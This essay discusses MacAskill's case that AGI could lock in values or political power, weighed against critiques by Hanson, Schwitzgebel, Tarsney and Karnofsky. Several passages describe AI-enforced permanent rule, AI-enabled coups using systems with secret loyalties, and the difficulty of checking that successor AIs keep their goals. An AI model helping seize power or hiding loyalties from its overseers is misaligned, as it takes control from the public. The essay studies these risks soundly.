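Many people would call such an effect lock-in. MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under their definition, a feature of society is locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards.

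MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available, but he treats path dependence as the central idea. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but a dictator's laws might be just as permanent if he could change them and never wants to. The word also suggests that society stands still. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, yet the distant future could still be very different from what it would have been under China. Because "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree, there is no sharp line between lock-in and weaker path dependence.

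According to Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, a choice changes the long-run future only if both its result and the alternative would last. If a good law would have passed 20 years later anyway, passing it now makes only 20 years' difference, however long it stays in force. Many AI choices probably fail this test. A developer that leaves useful text out of one model's training data can include it in the next model's, so the omission matters only until then, unless something permanent happens first.

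### How a society could stop changing

Values have changed through history partly because the people who held them died. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she died in 1558 and her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass. MacAskill thinks new technology could remove death and most other obstacles to permanent rule. His argument relies mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can.

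Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, puts it in charge of police and military robots, and stores copies of its weights in several places. The working systems will change as they learn, so officials sometimes reload the original AGI and ask it whether the working systems still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could check what the other's AI systems were trained to do.

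Rulers might also stay in power themselves, through medicine that stops ageing or as digital copies. If Stalin could have copied his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled every post in the Politburo and the army with a copy of himself. A dictator who could design citizens never to rebel wouldn't need to watch them. Values could also become fixed without a dictator if each generation chose the moral views of its successors, whether children or AI systems. People who could edit their own minds might make themselves unable to doubt a religion or a political party.

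Other developments would reduce the shocks that have upset past regimes. Once people have invented nearly everything they can, new technology stops shifting the balance of power. Better forecasting would save rulers from mistakes, and a single world power would have no foreign rivals. Even with several powers, borders could freeze if territory became much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill thinks this may be true of star systems, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely.

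### Ten years of power, then twenty

A group doesn't need all of this technology when it first takes power. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible.

The idea conflicts with the wash-out objection, which usually assumes a steady risk that an action's effects will end. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel gives an example where the chain of effects from a present action has a 50% chance of breaking each century, so its chance of surviving a billion years is about one in 10 to the power of three million. He also considers a much lower risk of 1% per million years, starting 10,000 years from now. The chance of lasting a billion years is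 still only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.004%.

The next table uses invented figures to compare a steady risk with two versions of escape velocity. Every row starts with a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years. In the last two rows, each figure includes the full risk of any period that has begun by the date shown.

| Risk of losing power | In power after 1,000 years | After a million years | After a billion years |
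|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every ten years | 0.003% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10% per period, with each period twice as long as the last | 48% | 17% | 6% |
| As above, but the risk also halves each period | 81% | 81% | 81% |

As with the competing data formats, the rate of change matters more than whether change is strictly impossible. MacAskill gives reasons why a regime's risk of ending might keep falling, but no past regime has kept that risk falling for long. Surviving ten years shows only that a regime can handle the dangers of that decade.

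### Does a copy keep its purpose?

Preserving an AGI's weights is the easiest part of the scheme. Suppose a government keeps three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, and repairs any copy that differs from the other two. The chance that at least two are corrupt at the same check is about 0.03%, and more copies would lower it further. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, thinks this kind of error correction could keep a digital society stable for billions of years.

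But keeping the AGI's weights unchanged doesn't guarantee that the constitution stays the same. The stored AGI has no information about events since its training, so somebody has to describe each new case to it, and whoever writes the description can influence the answer. If it is trained further on those events, it is no longer the original. If its original training gave it a wrong reading of a clause, every copy has the same error, and comparing copies won't reveal it. It may also have to judge systems much more capable than itself, which could hide a change in their goals. MacAskill's scheme therefore needs reliable ways to give an AGI a complicated goal and to confirm later that its successors share it, and nobody has these yet.

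The economist Robin Hanson raises a related objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He points out that cities and firms can outlive all their members, but their values often change. Software can also last forever, yet it "consistently rots". A ruler who controlled all the surrounding programs and machines might prevent this decay. Hanson's objection is therefore most convincing when an institution exists alongside others it doesn't control.

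### What if rivals remain?

Karnofsky believes that technology could remove ageing, natural disasters and internal disorder as sources of change, but he is much less confident about attacks from outside. He suggests that these attacks might end if the first country to automate research gained an overwhelming lead, if the main powers agreed to divide the galaxy, or if settlements in space were too hard to attack.

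A lead in AI matters more when AI is improving faster. A country three months ahead of its rival has AI that is about 19% more capable if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. This is why MacAskill expects a small lead to become decisive in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance of one starting within ten years at over one in three. Hanson is sceptical of such sudden takeovers. He adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

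Competition could also fix values without anyone taking over. Hanson distinguishes a takeover by one immortal power from a slow contest in which the values that spread best become the most common. Karnofsky describes one possible result, a galaxy full of digital beings that do little except work and fight for resources. If the same values would win no matter which values people started with, this would be lock-in without path dependence, like Arthur's market in which every buyer wanted the same technology. People could then change the long-run outcome only by preventing the contest, and Karnofsky thinks they may lose the chance to do that this century.

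### Is past change evidence about the future?

Almost nothing people have built has lasted unchanged for long, which seems to support the wash-out objection. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles into a slot. However, we know that roulette balls settle because we have seen it happen many times, and we have no such observations for civilisations.

Every past ruler died, so history is more useful for judging whether rulers can carry out very long plans than for predicting what rulers who never die would do. Many rulers tried to found something permanent and failed. MacAskill's best counterexample is the US Constitution, which has preserved liberal values in recognisable form for more than two centuries. He suggests that if the United States built those values into institutions enforced by AGI, its founders would have influenced the very distant future.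 The example shows that an influence can last, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted this one, because the founders could not have foreseen AGI.

In his book, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls three claims behind this comparison contentious: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from plasticity to rigidity. The third claim matters less than the second, because new technology might make lasting rule possible even if no earlier society had ever become rigid. But if people can't shape future values on purpose, knowing that society will set is of little practical use.

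### What a third of the variance means

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He doesn't derive this figure from a model, so it is a judgement. Let *V* be the value of the future and *F* be everything that happens this century. The estimate is then

E[Var(*V* | *F*)] ≈ ⅔ Var(*V*),

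where Var measures how spread out the possible values are and E is the average over the ways the century could go.

Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. The variance is 50², or 2,500. It falls by a third if this century's events move the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%. It also falls by a third, on average, if events have a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise leave the odds even. Most people would prepare quite differently for these two cases. MacAskill's mechanisms seem closer to the second case, because several of them either give somebody lasting control or don't.

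Variance can fall without anyone steering the outcome. A coin toss could settle it, or people might just learn something that was already true, such as how far away the nearest aliens are. To choose well now, people need to be able to tell which choices make the good outcome more likely.

The critics' case is strongest here. Schwitzgebel shows how easily a calculation can support an absurd plan. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightens the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel argues that people can invent equally plausible stories for opposite policies, and that over a billion years they have no good way to choose between them.

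Tarsney adds that even experts forecast politics badly, and that it is hard to find anyone who correctly predicted the effects of their actions centuries ahead. He compared spending $1 million on health programmes in poor countries with spending it on preventing pandemics that could end civilisation. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, the health programmes would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, while later events could cancel the lasting difference that pandemic prevention is meant to make. Tarsney found that the case for prioritising the distant future looks strong for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

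MacAskill's argument that some political arrangements could last is more convincing than his claim that we can predict their value. Their value is easiest to predict in extreme cases. People who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, as he notes, so a permanent world dictatorship would probably be worse than a world with many centres of power. Predicting which of two decent constitutions would be better in a million years is much harder. Schwitzgebel himself thinks we should plan for the next thousand years, and that horizon is long enough to justify taking the risks from AI seriously.

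### How much depends on today's training choices?

Most of MacAskill's mechanisms depend on later political events, such as who controls the first AGI and how countries divide space. Today's training data could affect those events only through a long series of models. If a trait had a 70% chance of passing from each generation of models to the next, it would have about a 3% chance of surviving ten generations. Developers can also correct many traits easily once they notice them, as Tice and colleagues' late additions of alignment text suggest. To become permanent, a trait would have to become part of a lasting institution before anyone removed it.

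Choices about whom a model obeys could influence who ends up in power. MacAskill discusses these choices in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), drawing on a study of AI-enabled coups. A small group might seize power using AI systems that were loyal to a leader instead of an institution, or that had secret loyalties. It might also use its sole access to systems with exceptional military or hacking skills. A developer could reduce the danger by training its models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, testing them for secret loyalties, and limiting what even its own executives can do with them.

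If these safeguards prevented a permanent dictatorship, their effect would last even if every developer dropped them the following year. But they would have to be in place when somebody could seize lasting power, so a safeguard adopted today and dropped in two years might achieve nothing. The models in use at that point matter far more than today's, except to the extent that today's models, staff and rules shape them.

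### Laws with expiry dates

MacAskill suggests several ways to keep society's options open, though he warns that nobody has examined them in depth and that some may be harmful. One is to have any major new law or institution end after a set time, perhaps 20 years, unless people vote to renew it. Thomas Jefferson proposed something similar in a letter to Madison, arguing that every law naturally expires after 19 years. MacAskill thinks expiry dates would be especially useful for decisions we don't yet know how to make well, such as what rights to give AI systems and who may use resources in space.

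Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide communications satellite network, shows that starting with temporary agreements can work. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

If AI greatly speeds up progress, 20 years may be far too long. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead. For example, a law might expire once the world has used, in total, ten times as much computation as it used in the law's first year. That would take ten years if yearly use stayed constant, but less than three and a half if it doubled each year.

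MacAskill's other proposals would delay decisions that are hard to reverse. Countries could restrict claims on resources in space, or require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. The United States and China could agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year. Each would be tempted to cheat, but each could watch the other and respond, and neither would want an economy that doubled every six months. Or one country could build a long lead and then slow down safely. This would bring that country closer to the dominance he wants to prevent, so he favours it only if power within the country is widely distributed.

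Hanson sees a similar danger in MacAskill's wider programme, because a central power strong enough to limit competition and give humanity time to reflect would also be strong enough to fix its own values permanently. An expiry date helps only if that power has to obey it. If an AGI enforced the law, its developers would need to train it to stop on the expiry date, and someone else would need to be able to check that it had stopped. Good laws would expire too, so a ban on AI-assisted coups could lapse because a divided legislature failed to renew it.

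Even a successful series of temporary commitments might only postpone lock-in. Karnofsky points out that an open society can choose lock-in at any time but may never be able to undo it. If an open society had a 1% chance of choosing lock-in each decade, the chance that it would do so within 1,000 years would be about 63%. A delay could still give people time to find out which arrangements they would regret.
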